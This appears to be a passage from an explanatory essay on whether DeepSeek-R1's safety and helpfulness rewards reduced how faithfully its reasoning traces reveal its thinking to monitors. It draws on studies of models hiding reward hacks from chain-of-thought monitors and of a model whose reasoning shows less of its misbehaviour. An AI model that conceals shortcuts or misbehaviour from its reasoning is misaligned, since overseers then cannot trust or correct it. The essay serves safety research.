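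However, a trace can predict the answer without being faithful. In the earlier example of the leaked answer key, the medical argument for option B predicts the answer perfectly but hides the real reason for it. The method also trains the reasoning directly, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally try to avoid, although it is meant to make the trace more informative rather than more acceptable.

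### Other causes of less readable reasoning

A model can become hard to monitor even if its developer never grades its reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, studies two abilities that make reasoning traces less dependable: solving problems without writing any reasoning, and controlling what the reasoning contains, which the researchers call controllability.

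The first ability, doing tasks without a trace, improves with better pretraining, which Wang and colleagues measure by perplexity. Perplexity is lower when a base model predicts text better. Certain changes in architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase the second ability. The researchers call both measures imperfect substitutes for monitorability, but conclude that models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

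The second ability can also go unnoticed for some time. Cheng points out that Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro before CoTControl, a benchmark for controllability, existed. When someone later tested the model, it scored higher than any current model.

OpenAI has already seen monitorability decline in one of its models. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehavior than that of earlier models. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-authored *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, the 2025 multi-laboratory paper that called for developers to report such changes. The paper also warned that monitoring misses some misbehavior and recommended using it alongside other safety methods.

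Some of these causes were present in R1's training too. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning in two stages, and models wrote most of Dev3's fine-tuning data. If R1's traces are less open than they could be, the safety reward is only one possible reason.

### How far the evidence applies to R1

The accidents differ from R1's final stage in what the training targeted and how much of it reached the reasoning.

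| Case | What the reward or penalty targeted | Extent | Effect on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's run | Shortcuts | One small run | Unmentioned share of hacks rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Varied with the task | About 8% of episodes | Unknown |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Quality of the response | 1.5% of responses | No measurable change |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Harmful content | Perhaps 2% of the final stage | Not measured |

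Safety prompts made up 7% or 8% of the whole collection, and DeepSeek used the safety reward model for at most 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final reinforcement learning stage. The safety reward model therefore scored an estimated 2% of the stage's responses, or just under, assuming DeepSeek drew prompts in proportion to their share of the collection during those steps.

#### Harmful text and shortcuts

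The difference in what the training targets probably matters most. A shortcut affects the finished work whether or not it is mentioned in the trace, so removing the mention only makes the problem harder to find. A poison recipe is dangerous as text, so keeping it out of the trace improves safety even if the recipe is still stored in R1's weights.

Another difference is that the rewards conflicted in Google's run but mostly didn't in R1's. Yan and Hewitt cite Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning can become less transparent when the reward for reasoning conflicts with the reward for the output. A model that takes shortcuts gains reward on the task but loses reward if its reasoning discusses them. On R1's safety prompts, no helpfulness score rewarded a dangerous answer, and a clean trace should not have earned one a good score. R1 could gain from a cleaner trace mainly when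 its summary was already safe, as in response B of the poison example.

The reasoning trace could still have become less useful as evidence. If the safety reward model gave lower scores to traces in which R1 mentioned a danger or doubted a user's story, R1 would have learned to write less about those dangers and doubts, which a monitor would want to know about.

#### Whether 400 steps were enough

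The short duration is only partly reassuring, because Yan and Hewitt's models learned to exceed the word limit in 120 steps. If each step used 16 prompts with eight responses per prompt, that was about 15,000 responses, fewer than the roughly 37,000 that R1's safety reward model could have scored. But their reward pushed every response in the same direction, while R1 was also training on mathematics, code and ordinary requests. Their experiment also tested pressure on outputs, so it does not directly estimate how fast a safety reward would change a reasoning trace.

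OpenAI's reassuring result doesn't settle the matter either. Redwood Research assumes, as a rough approximation, that pressure on reasoning is proportional to the amount of graded text multiplied by how much of the score depends on the reasoning. By the earlier estimates, OpenAI's graders may have scored 150 billion tokens and R1's safety reward model at most 53 million. If R1's safety scores depended entirely on its traces, the total pressure would be equal when the reasoning determined about 0.035% of the OpenAI grader's score:

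$$\frac{53 \text{ million}}{150 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.035\%$$

OpenAI's checks could not distinguish an influence that small from none. R1's traces may therefore have been under more pressure than GPT-5.4 Thinking's, despite the far smaller amount of text.

R1's behavior suggests the effect on its reasoning was limited. Its traces still failed HarmBench far more often than its final summaries did, so the safety reward had not consistently kept harmful material out of its reasoning. In Young's tests, R1 acknowledged about three quarters of the hints it followed. Each result would be unlikely if 400 steps had made R1 conceal its reasoning in general, but they don't rule out a narrower change, such as fewer remarks about why a request is dangerous.

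#### The helpfulness reward

More of R1's responses were probably exposed to the other kind of pressure, which comes from reward biases that the prompt does not mention. The general set had about five helpfulness prompts for every safety prompt, and DeepSeek reports that the helpful reward model had systematic biases. Yan and Hewitt's judging task is the closest parallel, because its reward also contained an unmentioned bias. The traces revealed less on that task than on any of the others.

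If DeepSeek-V3 consistently preferred answers with a confident tone, and the helpful reward model learned this preference, R1 could have become more confident in its final summaries while its traces still covered only the user's question. Someone reading the traces could not have told that the tone came from the reward. Limiting the preference rewards to 400 steps would have restrained this effect too.

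#### A test for R1

Researchers could adapt Google's third measurement to R1 by collecting unsafe final summaries from Dev3 and from R1 and calculating what share of each set followed a trace with no sign of harm. If that share rose during the final stage while unsafe traces became rarer, R1 would have repeated the pattern in Google's run. If unsafe summaries and unsafe traces both became rarer, the safety reward would have worked as DeepSeek intended.

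Li, Hou and colleagues found severe harm in R1's answer but not in its reasoning trace on 0.03% of their prompts, or about 12 out of 41,000. There is no such figure for Dev3, the checkpoint before the final stage, so we can't tell whether that stage raised or lowered the rate.
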